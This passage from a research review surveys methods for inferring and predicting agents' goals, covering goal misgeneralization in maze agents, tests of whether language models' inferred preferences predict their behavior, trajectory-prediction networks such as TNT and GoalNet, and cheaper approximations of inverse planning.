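change in value = (1/τ − v_goal) × similarity(object, goal) / similarity(goal, goal)

where v_goal is the goal's value before training. The similarities are not based on how alike the objects look to people. The researchers fitted them to the choices of many agents, and they allow some features to matter more than others. The cross has the strongest effect of any feature and black, the color of the maze walls, has the weakest.

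Suppose an agent has trained only on red crosses. For this agent, the fitted value is about 0.7 for a black cross and about −1.3 for a red ring. In a maze with both, the method predicts that the agent will reach the black cross first 62% of the time, the red ring first 8% of the time and neither 30% of the time.

The formula also explains why earlier training matters. If the agent then trains on black crosses, their value only has to rise from 0.7 to 1.4. In an untrained agent, it would have to rise from −1.2, so the experienced agent learns much less about the color black. Brown and Young found the same pattern in real agents, which valued the new feature of the second goal much less when the two training goals shared a feature.

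The method uses the same 57 fitted numbers for all agents. The table shows the average KL divergence between the predicted and observed choices, where lower is better. For the last two columns, the researchers fitted the method to simpler kinds of training and tested it on kinds not used in the fitting.

| Predictor | Held-out training histories | Fitted to one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
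|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same method, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same method, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

Scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices had a divergence of 0.092, so predictions from the training history alone achieve nearly four-fifths of the improvement that such scores can make over equal probabilities. When fitted to all the data, latent policy gradients identified the preferred object in 79% or 88% of pairs, depending on which near-ties are excluded.

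In Bayesian terms, the method supplies a prior over an agent's goals, which an observer could update after watching the agent in a few tests. Brown and Young did not try this. They also did not compare their method with a network trained to predict choices directly from training histories, so the results do not show that simulating how preferences develop is necessary. They used only one network design and trained each agent from a single random starting point, though they argue that the many related training histories partly make up for this.

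### Cheese or corner

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, networks learned to find cheese that was always in or near the top-right corner of a maze. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of these networks, which had been trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

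The researchers recorded the network's behavior in 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at some point, which they call the decision square. Always predicting that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, was right 82.4% of the time on held-out mazes. It used three features:

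- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The network was less likely to go to the cheese when any of these distances was larger. The regression is a direct behavior model, but it predicts only whether the network reaches the cheese. To predict its path, the observer still needs a planner or another model of how the network moves.

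The regression results count against explaining the choice with a planner that values both the cheese and the corner and discounts each by the number of steps needed to reach it. Straight-line distance should not matter to such a planner, because the mazes have no loops and there is only one direct route to each place. Yet leaving out the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese lowered the regression's accuracy to 81.7%, about as much as leaving out the number of steps did (81.9%). The planner should also consider how far away the corner is, but the number of steps from the decision square to the corner did not help predict the choice on its own.

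Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the network's pursuit of it, and that the network has several goals that depend on context. A script that goes to the cheese if it looks close and otherwise heads for the corner could describe the same behavior. But the evidence that straight-line distance to the cheese matters is not strong. It is highly correlated with the number of steps to the cheese, and the researchers are more confident that the number of steps matters. In all 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, more steps to the cheese and a greater distance between the cheese and the corner made the network less likely to pursue the cheese. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese had no effect in three of the networks and the opposite effect in one.

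The researchers also found 11 channels, or grids of internal values, in the main network that track where the cheese is. Changing a single value in one channel often made the network go to the corresponding place in the maze, though this worked less well for places far from its usual route to the corner. When the researchers replaced the values in all 11 channels with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases. It changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. The network therefore uses an internal record of the cheese's location, but a simple rule for approaching cheese would also require one, so this is not evidence of planning.

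### Do inferred goals predict language models?

In a full test on a language model agent, researchers would infer the agent's goal from its behavior in some situations, use that goal to predict its behavior in a different kind of situation, and compare the prediction with one from a model that does not use goals. They do not seem to have published such a test, although a few studies from 2025 and 2026 come close.

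The closest study is *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026). Zhou and Ackerman asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a utility to each outcome. These utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won. If the utilities describe goals that guide a model's behavior, the model should do better work for an outcome it ranks highly.

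Promising a model an outcome it ranked higher did not measurably improve its work. Other language models, which judged the work without seeing the promised outcome, preferred the version written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. The models could have done better, because the judges preferred the version written after a request for effort 76.8% of the time. They preferred the version from a model told it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" 61.2% of the time. In this test, the fitted utilities did not help predict the quality of the work, but a direct model that predicts better work after a request for effort would have.

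The models may still have goals despite these results. A model may doubt that the sponsor exists, and a planner that leaves out this doubt would predict too much effort. Harmful outcomes also had some effect. Work for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for which the prompt mentioned no cause. This could reflect a goal of avoiding harm or a trained reaction to harmful requests, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

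Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, tested a more distant kind of generalization, from choices in dilemmas to safety on a separate benchmark. They used models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas to infer how each model ranks 16 values. They then compared the rankings of 28 models with the models' scores on HarmBench, which tests whether a model assists with misuse such as cybercrime. Six values had statistically significant correlations with the scores, ranging in size from 0.40 to 0.55. For example, models that ranked privacy higher tended to be safer, while models that ranked care higher tended to be less safe.

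About one of 16 unrelated values would reach significance by chance, so finding six suggests a real connection. But the study compares whole models and does not predict what a model will do in a given situation. It also does not compare values with other possible predictors, such as each model's developer or its general tendency to refuse requests. Asking the models about their values would have been a poor substitute for observing their choices. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ranked privacy 14th when asked, but it came first in their choices.

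Other researchers predict language models without inferring any goal. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) fine-tunes models to show a persona in one domain and measures how often it appears in others. The relationship often follows a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new domain) ≈ a + b Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which stretches out rates near 0 and 1. An observer needs measurements from other fine-tuned models to estimate a and b, but doesn't need to know why the persona spreads. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026), a model trained to forecast another model's behavior did better than two frontier models without this training. It kept its lead on questions about numerical data, which its training had excluded, although the training questions came from the same collection. Neither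 study includes a goal-based predictor, so they show that direct models can generalize to some new situations but not that they do so better than inverse planning would.

### Human expectations about a trained agent's goals

When people infer someone's goal from a few actions, they rely on what they know people usually want. This knowledge may be misleading for trained networks, and experience with one network may not apply to another. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It followed color, going to the gem in 89% of 102 tests. For Brown and Young's agents, shape usually mattered more than color. Even two networks with the same design and training could differ because of their random starting points. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests this with 100 maze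 agents that differ only in their random seeds.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested how well human psychology predicts the behavior of language models. For each of 24 traits, such as power-seeking or cooperation, they fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of the trait and measured the effect on the other 23. They then compared several ways of predicting these effects. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and observed changes.

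| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning applied to other models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Best forecast by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 |
| How the traits are related in people | 0.32 |

Human psychology helped somewhat, but training for cooperation made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests and less agreeable, the opposite of what we would expect from human psychology. Claude Opus 5.5 estimated how traits are related in people, and errors in those estimates may account for part of the low correlation. The traits are also broader than goals. Still, a developer could better predict the effects of a training method by trying it on another model than by reasoning from human personality.

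## Neural networks with an explicit goal variable

A neural network can follow the two steps of inverse planning without containing a planner. One part of the network estimates where the agent is going, and another part predicts how the agent will get there:

P(path | x) = Σ P(g | x) P(path | g, x)

Here x is everything the network observes, such as a map and the agent's recent movements, and the sum runs over the possible goals g. Inverse planning uses a formula of the same form, but it gets the two probabilities from Bayes' rule and a planner, while the network learns them from data. On an unfamiliar road, the network can still predict well if it picks out sensible goals and people move toward a nearby goal in much the same way everywhere.

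### Where the goal comes from

Some networks train on examples that come with the goal as a label. For drivers, this label costs nothing, because every recording shows where the car was a few seconds later. That position may not be anything the driver wanted. If a car is stuck behind a truck, its labeled goal is a spot behind the truck. Goals that are not places take more work to label. To predict how people handle objects, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze2HOI*, manually annotated 9,038 intentions and checked them against video of what the hands did next. (Networks can also train on the inferences of an inverse planner, which a later section covers.)

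Other networks take the possible goals from a map, for example by listing every lane a car could follow from its current position. The list changes with the road layout, but the network still has to learn which goals drivers tend to choose.

Many networks have only a latent vector, a short list of numbers whose meaning nobody specifies. Such a network makes several predictions by drawing random vectors and turning each into a path. A vector might encode a destination, a speed or an unnamed mixture of factors. ToMnet's character vectors had no labels either.

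### Target-driven prediction

*TNT* (2020), by researchers at Waymo and Google, objects that latent vectors are hard to interpret and that an observer has to draw many samples to answer a question such as how likely a car is to turn left. Its alternative is a network that predicts explicit targets, meaning positions the agent might occupy at the end of the prediction period. The network first encodes the map and the recent movements of nearby agents as a list of numbers, x. It then works in three stages:

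1. **Target prediction.** For a car, the network considers about 1,000 points along nearby lanes. For a pedestrian, it uses the points of a grid. It gives each point τ a score f and converts the scores into probabilities, P(τ | x) = exp f(τ, x) / Σ exp f(τ′, x). This resembles the Boltzmann rule, but f is a learned score rather than the value of a plan. The network also shifts each point slightly, then keeps the 50 most probable.
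2. **Motion estimation.** For each target, the network outputs one path that ends there. During training, it receives the true endpoint instead of a predicted one.
3. **Scoring.** The network scores the complete paths, since a plausible target may require an implausible path. It then drops near-duplicates and keeps six.

The researchers compared TNT with two other designs on Argoverse, using two seconds of movement to predict the next three. DESIRE uses a latent vector. MultiPath groups the paths in its training data to find a fixed set of typical paths, then chooses from these and adjusts them. All three encoded the scene the same way. The table gives errors in meters for the best of six predictions.

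| Predictor | Average error | Error at the final position |
|---|---|---|
| DESIRE | 0.92 | 1.77 |
| MultiPath | 0.80 | 1.68 |
| TNT before scoring | 0.88 | 1.63 |
| TNT | 0.73 | 1.29 |

TNT did best, but most of its lead over MultiPath came from the scoring stage. Before scoring, its average error was larger than MultiPath's. The comparison therefore doesn't show that predicting a target is enough to make a network more accurate.

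Sampling ten paths to each target instead of one gave better evidence that targets are informative. It lowered the average error only from 0.73 to 0.71 meters, so a car's position in three seconds largely determines the path it takes to get there.

Pedestrians' paths are less constrained. *It Is Not the Journey but the Destination* (2020) presents PECNet, which predicts where a pedestrian will be in 4.8 seconds and then fills in the path. On drone videos of a university campus, its average error was 17.3 pixels when it made a single prediction. A version given the true endpoint still had an average error of 8.2 pixels, about half as much.

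For drivers, knowing the route may help even less on average. *SD-RouteFusion* (2026) used 480,000 driving scenarios to test a network that predicts the path of the car it is installed in. Giving the network the car's navigation route reduced its average error by 10.5%. Most stretches of road probably have only one sensible way to go, so the route adds little information.

### Goals that adapt to the map

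Zhang, Su and colleagues (2020) developed GoalNet at Uber and described it in *Map-Adaptive Goal-Based Trajectory Prediction*. Sun and colleagues' study lacked a network that has to predict positions along a route, and GoalNet comes close to being one. It finds the lanes within two meters of a car and follows every branch for 80 meters. Each resulting path is a possible goal, so a five-way intersection produces more goals than a straight road.

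GoalNet describes a car's movement by how far it has gone along a path and how far it is from the path's center. In these terms, following a sharp bend looks much like driving straight ahead. The network gives each goal a probability and predicts a path for it. It also makes one prediction without a goal, for drivers whose movements the lanes don't explain, such as those pulling onto the shoulder. In one example, the network gave this goal-free prediction a probability of 27% for a car that was passing another and not quite following its lane, compared with 2% for a car that was following its lane normally.

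Zhang and colleagues trained GoalNet and two other networks in one American city and tested them in another with more unusual road layouts. The table gives the average displacement error in meters for each network's most probable path. MTP learns to output three different paths without using goals.

| Predictor | Familiar city | New city | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoalNet | 2.59 | 2.62 | 1.2% |
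| MTP | 2.66 | 2.89 | 8.7% |
| MultiPath | 2.86 | 3.30 | 15.4% |

GoalNet had only a small lead over MTP in the familiar city, so most of its advantage appeared when the roads changed. We would expect this if goals taken from the map help a network to generalize. However, GoalNet received the lanes directly, whereas the other two networks received the map as an image and had to learn to recognize lanes. The way GoalNet measures positions also helps, since the error for turning cars rose from 3.44 to 3.66 meters when Zhang and colleagues removed this feature. The experiment can't separate these benefits from the benefit of having goals.

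Later networks often use goals that do not adapt to the map. The driving network MTR, for example, starts from "intention points", which it finds by grouping the endpoints of paths in its training data. *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) replaced these with points that depend on the scene, but only for vehicles. It reports gains of 7% and 10% in a precision score for pedestrians, whose points it did not change, so better goals do not obviously explain those gains.

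*Recall to Predict* (2026) argues that goal-based methods such as TNT pass any errors in the map into the prediction, which is a reason not to depend on maps. Sun and colleagues' planner had this problem when its route was wrong.

### Plans from a learned reward map

Unlike TNT and GoalNet, the predictor in *Trajectory Forecasts in Unknown Environments Conditioned on Grid-Based Plans* (Deo and Trivedi, 2020) computes plans, using a form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It divides an overhead view of the agent's surroundings into a 25-by-25 grid. For each cell, a network outputs one reward for passing through and another for stopping there. These rewards depend on what the scene looks like around the cell, the agent's speed, and where the cell lies relative to the agent's direction of movement.

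A planner then treats the agent as moving from cell to cell. In each cell, it can go up, down, left or right, or end its trip. The planner works backward from the last step, using

Q(s, a) = r_path(s) + V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

If the agent ends its trip, V(s′) is the reward for stopping in its current cell. Suppose passing through a cell has a reward of −0.5, stopping there has a reward of −3, and the only useful neighboring cell has a V of −1. Then Q is −3.5 for stopping and −1.5 for moving on, so the agent stops with probability 0.12. The modeler doesn't have to list the possible destinations in advance, because the policy gives every cell some probability of being one.

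The predictor samples many plans from this policy. A plan is a series of cells without timing, so another network combines it with the agent's past movement to predict a position for each moment. The predictor then groups similar paths and keeps 10 or 20. Like the driving weights described earlier, the learned rewards carry over to new places.

Direct predictors have difficulty keeping their predicted paths on the road in new places. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, realistically altered the roads in benchmark scenes and made leading networks predict a path off the road in more than 60% of the scenes. They searched for alterations that would cause failures, so the figure doesn't measure how often the networks fail on ordinary new roads.

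Deo and Trivedi tested their predictor on the Stanford Drone dataset, where the training and test scenes come from different parts of a campus, and on nuScenes. They also removed parts of the predictor to see what each contributed. One version replaced the plans with a latent vector. Another kept the plans but assumed the agent follows them at constant speed. A third chose moves on the grid by behavior cloning, without learning a reward. The table gives the average error for the best of 20 predictions on the Stanford data, in pixels, and the best of 10 on nuScenes, in meters, along with the share of predicted points that lay off the road or path.

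| Version | Stanford error | Stanford off-road | nuScenes error | nuScenes off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent vector, no plans | 12.17 | 11% | 1.27 | 10% |
| Plans at constant speed | 16.10 | 9% | 4.05 | 2% |
| Plans from behavior cloning | 11.56 | 6% | 1.15 | 4% |
| Plans from learned rewards | 10.97 | 6% | 1.16 | 3% |

Adding plans to the network reduced both kinds of error and kept many more predictions on the road. Whether the plans came from a learned reward or a cloned policy made little difference. The learned reward lowered the error by 5% on the Stanford data and made no real difference on nuScenes. When the predictors made only five predictions on the Stanford data, the advantage almost disappeared (15.90 against 15.93 pixels). So most of the benefit came from choosing a route on the grid before predicting exact positions, which a direct behavior model can also do.

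### Separate outputs for desires and beliefs

All these networks have a variable for the agent's destination but none for its reasons for going there. By contrast, BDIBottleneck, the network in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, has separate outputs for an agent's desires and beliefs. It predicts the destinations of simulated pedestrians on a map with 24 places of six types, such as places to eat or study. Each pedestrian has stable preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. On each trip, it picks a type of place, then a place of that type that it believes is open, and takes a nearly shortest path there.

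The network uses ten earlier trips by the same pedestrian to estimate how much the pedestrian likes each place. It compares those trips with five recent ones to estimate which places the pedestrian believes are open, since a pedestrian who stops visiting a favorite place may think it has closed. A goal predictor then receives only these estimates, 48 numbers in total, and a summary of the current path. This restriction is the "bottleneck" in the network's name. Training uses the true desires, beliefs and destinations from the simulator as labels.

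Three other networks help show what the labels and the bottleneck contribute. One receives only the current path, and another also receives the earlier trips. The third, a matched control, receives the same trips and trains on the same labels as BDIBottleneck, but its goal predictor can use everything the network has extracted from the trips. The table gives the percentage of destinations each predictor got right given the first half of the path. "New beliefs" means combinations of places believed to be closed that never occurred in training.

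| Predictor | Familiar agents | New agents | New beliefs | New agents and beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current path only | 28.0 | 26.5 | 25.8 | 27.5 |
| With earlier trips | 31.5 | 28.8 | 26.3 | 28.3 |
| With labels (matched control) | 31.5 | 27.5 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| With labels and bottleneck | 36.3 | 36.1 | 34.4 | 38.0 |
| Inverse planner | 34.8 | 40.4 | 34.0 | 39.8 |

BDIBottleneck and the inverse planner were about equally accurate for familiar agents. BDIBottleneck led by 1.5 points, which could easily be chance with 480 test trips. The planner led by about four points for new agents. It also made better use of the rest of the path, and after 90% of it was right 67.7% of the time for familiar agents, compared with 58.5% for BDIBottleneck. The planner had the advantage of assuming, correctly, that pedestrians take nearly shortest paths.

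In these results, the labels alone changed accuracy by about two points at most, while the bottleneck added five to nine points. However, in a separate check with five training runs per network, the matched control did better than BDIBottleneck, at 25.3% to 19.6%. The two were about equal when the training data contained many more false beliefs. The reason for the reversal is unclear, so the bottleneck may not improve accuracy.

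Every trip also took place on the same map, so the tests show that the network can handle new agents and new combinations of beliefs, but they don't cover new environments. The network's outputs correspond to the 24 known places, so it would need a different design to make predictions on another campus, whereas the inverse planner would need only the new map.

### Editing desires and beliefs

Explicit variables let an observer ask what an agent would do if it wanted or believed something else. To test this, the researchers changed BDIBottleneck's estimates halfway along a path and checked how its predictions changed. In one change, they replaced a pedestrian's estimated desires with an equal liking for all places of one other type and no liking for anywhere else. This raised the predicted probability of going to a place of that type by 34 percentage points on average, which shows that the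 network uses its estimates of desires.

Changing beliefs had much less effect. When the researchers marked a pedestrian's actual destination as closed in the pedestrian's estimated beliefs, the predicted probability of going there fell by only 1.5 percentage points for familiar agents and 2.4 for new ones. The probability should have fallen to zero, because the simulated pedestrians never go to a place they believe is closed. An inverse planner that included this rule would have predicted zero.

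The network also estimated beliefs poorly. It classified 76% of them correctly, but always answering "open" would have been right about 86% of the time. Removing the belief output changed the accuracy of the network's destination predictions by less than one percentage point. Training a variable on belief labels does not ensure that the rest of the network will use it as a belief.

The researchers then made the same changes to the simulated pedestrians and let them choose again. The edited network's top prediction matched the new choice in 6–22% of cases, compared with about 4% for a random guess among 24 places. Edits to desires gave the highest match rate.

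Recordings of real people lack labels for desires and beliefs. The researchers suggest using the places someone often visits as a substitute for desire labels and, for beliefs, looking for people who change their route only after a public announcement that a service is disrupted. Nobody has yet trained the network on such substitutes.

An earlier network by the same team does not use these labels, but its results are hard to interpret. In *HiVAE*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) gave a network three layers of latent variables named after beliefs, desires and intentions, though they acknowledge that nothing ties the layers to actual mental states. They scored its predictions with the Brier score, which ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). HiVAE scored 0.10 after both 25% and 95% of the path, although the early part of a path should leave many destinations open. The researchers also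 changed the simulated agents' preferences. They expected this not to affect an inverse planner that uses only the current path, yet its score after 95% of the path worsened from 0.42 to about 1.26. They do not explain this, so the experiment is not good evidence that HiVAE handles changed preferences better than inverse planning does.

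## The cost of inverse planning and ways to approximate it

Once trained, a network such as ToMnet does the same small amount of computation for every prediction. An inverse planner must solve a separate planning problem for each combination of goal, belief and environment. It may have to repeat some of this work as new observations arrive, and it must plan again to predict the agent's behavior in a new environment.

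### Counting the plans

Suppose an agent in a ten-by-ten grid wants one of three objects. Value iteration, a standard planning method, gives every square a rough value and then improves all the values in repeated rounds, looking one step ahead each time. With 100 squares, four moves and 20 rounds, it calculates 8,000 action values for each goal. Now suppose the grid has three doors and the agent may be wrong about which are locked. The agent could hold any of eight beliefs about the doors, so the observer has 3 × 8 = 24 planning problems to solve, with 192,000 action values in total. A laptop can calculate these in a fraction of a second. This count applies only if the agent's beliefs stay fixed. If the agent expects to learn something on the way, a full plan also has to cover every belief it might come to hold.

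A household is much harder. If each of 20 objects can be in any of ten places, there are 10²⁰ arrangements, far too many for value iteration. A search algorithm such as A* avoids most of them by exploring only those that seem to lead toward the goal, but there are still too many hypotheses. If a person may want any three of the objects, there are 1,140 possible goals. The person may also believe that each of the three is in any of the ten places, which gives 1,000 beliefs per goal and 1.14 million plans in all. At a hundredth of a second per plan, this takes more than three hours. The observer also has to search again when the agent leaves the one route a search covers, whereas value iteration covers every state, so its results can be reused as the agent moves.

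The number of plans grows even faster when agents reason about each other. To judge whether Bob is trying to help Alice, an observer must work out what Bob thinks Alice wants. This means simulating Bob's inverse planning for every hypothesis about Bob. If each inference considers ten hypotheses, one level of reasoning requires ten plans, two levels require 100 and three require 1,000.

*A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, 2013) analyzes inverse planning using complexity theory. Goal inference of this kind is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the cases get larger. The paper also uses fixed-parameter tractability, which applies when the time becomes unmanageable only as certain quantities grow, so a large problem can still be easy if those quantities are small. The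 number of possible goals is an obvious concern because it can grow exponentially. If a goal can be any combination of 20 simpler goals, there are more than a million possible goals. But hardness results concern the worst cases, and everyday goals may be much easier to infer.

### Using a classical planner

One way to save effort is to use existing software. Classical planners search for a sequence of actions that leads from a given start to a given goal, and researchers have made them fast enough for large problems. Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010) uses such a planner to find two plans for each goal, the cheapest one that includes the observed actions and the cheapest one that does not. A goal becomes less likely as the extra cost of including the actions rises:

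P(actions | g) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × (cost with the actions − cost without them)))

Suppose someone has started down a corridor. The best route to the kitchen has a cost of 10 if it uses the corridor and 12 if it doesn't, while the best route to the office has a cost of 14 with the corridor and 10 without. If β is 1, the formula gives a probability of 0.88 that someone going to the kitchen would take the corridor, and 0.02 for someone going to the office. With equal priors, the probability that the person is going to the kitchen is 0.98. The observer needs only two plans per goal, and can save more time by using a planner that returns a good plan instead of the best one.

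The method assumes that the agent can still reach its goal, as Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. If someone who wants a gem uses their only key on the wrong door, no plan with that action leads to the gem, so the observer wrongly rules out the gem as their goal.

### Sequential inverse plan search

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' alternative assumes that agents plan a short way ahead, act, and then plan again. This can explain mistakes such as wasting a key, but it also saves time, because the observer doesn't have to plan any further ahead than the agent does. Their algorithm, sequential inverse plan search, works as follows:

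1. It draws a set of possible goals from the prior and gives each an equal weight.
2. For each goal, it runs a slightly random version of A* search that stops after exploring a limited number of states. The result is a partial plan toward a promising state.
3. After each observation, it raises the weights of hypotheses whose plans fit what happened and lowers the others.
4. It extends a plan only when the plan runs out or no longer applies to the current state.
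5. When a few hypotheses have most of the weight, it drops unlikely ones and copies likely ones. It can also try out goals close to the agent's position, or revise a plan from the point where it stopped matching the agent's path.

The researchers tested the algorithm on four tasks. In one, a taxi carries a passenger across a grid. In the others, an agent uses keys to reach a gem, stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, or attacks computer servers. The researchers compared the algorithm with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which used value iteration to compute a complete policy for each goal. The larger tasks had too many states for this, so they stopped value iteration after at most 250,000 updates. They also ran a version that concentrated on states along the paths used in the test, which a real observer could not know in advance.

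The table gives the percentage of cases in which the true goal had the highest probability after three-quarters of the path, and the average time per observed step.

| Task | Goals | States | Sequential inverse plan search | Complete policies | Complete policies, paths known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Keys and gems | 3 | about 10⁵ | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
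| Lettered blocks | 5 | about 10⁵ | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Server attacks | 20 | about 10³⁰ | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

On the taxi task, computing complete policies was faster and more accurate than limited search, so limited search has no advantage in a small environment. In the larger environments, limited search was more accurate and far faster than the standard version of value iteration. But the standard version did no better than guessing on two of the tasks because it had not finished its calculation. The version that was given the paths is probably a better guide to what exact inference could achieve, and it was 5 to 13 points more accurate than limited search on the three larger tasks.

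Some of the test paths came from simulated agents that planned in the limited way the algorithm assumes. The algorithm identified 73% of these agents' goals in the task with keys and 87% in the task with blocks. With paths from five people, the figures were 79% and 73%. The algorithm therefore seems to tolerate some differences between its model and how people plan.

These tests scored inferred goals, not predicted actions. But narrowing down the goals also reduces the computation needed to predict behavior in a new environment, because the observer has to plan only for the goals that remain plausible.

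### Goals suggested by cues

With only 20 goals, an observer can consider all of them. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, extended the method to a version of the task with lettered blocks in which the goal can be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks can spell. Depending on the blocks, there are between 145 and 807 such words. The cost of exact inference is proportional to

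number of goals × search steps per plan × number of observed actions

With 800 words, 100 search steps and ten actions, this comes to 800,000 search steps.

Their algorithm uses partly spelled words as cues. If someone has stacked the letters "ink", a simple statistical model of English quickly suggests "pink". Suppose the person then puts a "t" on top of the "p". The letters "ink" still suggest "pink", but anyone spelling that word would now have to take the "t" off again. A planner can detect this, so the algorithm uses cues to propose words and a planner to check them. Each new proposal gets the weight

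P(g) × P(actions | g) / Q(g | cues)

where Q is the probability that the cues suggest this word. Dividing by Q keeps a word from gaining weight just because it comes to mind easily. After each action, the algorithm proposes new words, updates the weights of the old ones and keeps a limited number.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured speed on a laptop in 16 scenarios. The careful planner in the table uses A* search and replans after every action, while the quick one uses a simpler search and replans after every second action.

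| Method | Seconds per action | Average probability of the true word |
|---|---|---|
| All words, quick planner | 7.31 | 0.153 |
| All words, careful planner | 37.95 | 0.186 |
| Cues and quick planner, 2 samples | 0.08 | 0.177 |
| Cues and quick planner, 20 samples | 0.44 | 0.173 |
| Cues and careful planner, 20 samples | 2.14 | 0.204 |
| Cues alone, 20 samples | 0.001 | 0.147 |

Using cues and a planner together was 17 to 90 times as fast as considering every word. Surprisingly for an approximation, it also gave the true word a slightly higher average probability, probably because a short list gives each word on it a large share of the probability. A true word that is missing from the list gets a probability of zero, which would make log loss infinite but isn't visible in the average. With two samples, the probability of the true word varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.22).

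When the word was "chump", exact inference gave it a noticeable probability two steps before the end. The two-sample version mostly missed it until the last step, because the blocks suggested more common words such as "jump". Most of the human participants missed it too. Overall, the two-sample version matched people's guesses better than exact inference did, with an overlap of 0.35 compared with 0.31. For comparison, the guesses of two random halves of the participants had an overlap of 0.44. A method that resembles people in this way may be a good model of how they infer goals, but it also risks missing the same goals.

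### Amortized inference for nested reasoning

A neural network can learn to suggest goals in tasks without such convenient cues. In amortized inference, the modeler simulates many agents with known goals, then trains a network to identify each agent's goal from its actions. The training minimizes

−average of ln q(g | observed actions)

where q is the probability that the network gives to the true goal. With enough data and a flexible enough network, q approaches the exact posterior for the simulated population. The planner does most of its work in advance, when it generates the training data.

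In *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, Jha, Le and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to agents that reason about each other. They train the networks one level at a time. The network that infers Alice's goals learns from episodes in which she acts alone. An observer can then use it to simulate how Bob infers her goal, and another network can learn from the two agents' interactions.

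In the first test, Alice wants to put two of ten blocks next to each other, and Bob wants either to help or to hinder her. With 45 possible pairs and two possible goals for Bob, there are 90 hypotheses. The network suggests goals for Alice, and a planner then checks how well each hypothesis explains what the agents did. With only six hypotheses, this method identified Bob's goal about as accurately as exact inference with all 90. Choosing hypotheses at random worked much worse. The network was a poor predictor by itself, identifying Alice's goal only about 17% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing, but several suggestions of that quality were enough for the planner to infer Bob's goal.

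The second test was to predict the actions of three simulated drivers approaching an intersection. Each driver may go straight, turn or honk at a driver who seems unaware of danger. Drivers cannot see behind buildings or other cars, so they have to infer one another's beliefs as well as goals. Inference with nine hypotheses was nearly as accurate as exact inference, which needed 72. A ToMnet trained on the same task became less accurate as the cars got closer together, and it never correctly predicted a honk.

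The researchers then added a fourth car, or replaced one driver with an inattentive one, without retraining the networks. Their method still did significantly better than ToMnet and random hypotheses. These are fairly small changes, and the simulated drivers plan the way the method assumes, so the results don't show how well it would predict real drivers on unfamiliar roads.

### What speed can cost

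If an observer uses the network's answer without checking it, the network is acting as a direct mapping from behavior to goals and, like ToMnet, is reliable only near its training cases. The observer can then lose the ability to handle new environments, which was the main reason for using a planner.

Replacing the planner itself with a neural network can reduce accuracy even in familiar kinds of environments, as it did when Shah and colleagues inferred the rewards of optimal agents.

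Checking the network's suggestions with a real planner avoids part of this problem. In a new maze, the planner still computes correct routes to the suggested goals, but it can't add a goal that the network missed. This failure is easy to overlook because Bayes' rule makes the posterior probabilities of the suggested goals add up to 1. If two suggested goals give the observed actions probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001, the posterior with equal priors is 91% for the better one, although neither explains the behavior well. An observer can guard against this by checking the probabilities of the actions under each goal before rescaling, and by adding random goals to the network's suggestions.

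### Inverse planners assisted by language models

Language models can suggest goals for a much wider range of situations, because they have learned from text about many kinds of human activity. Some systems combine them with a conventional planner. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), for example, infers goals from verbal descriptions, using a symbolic version of the scene and A* search to find the cost of the best plan.

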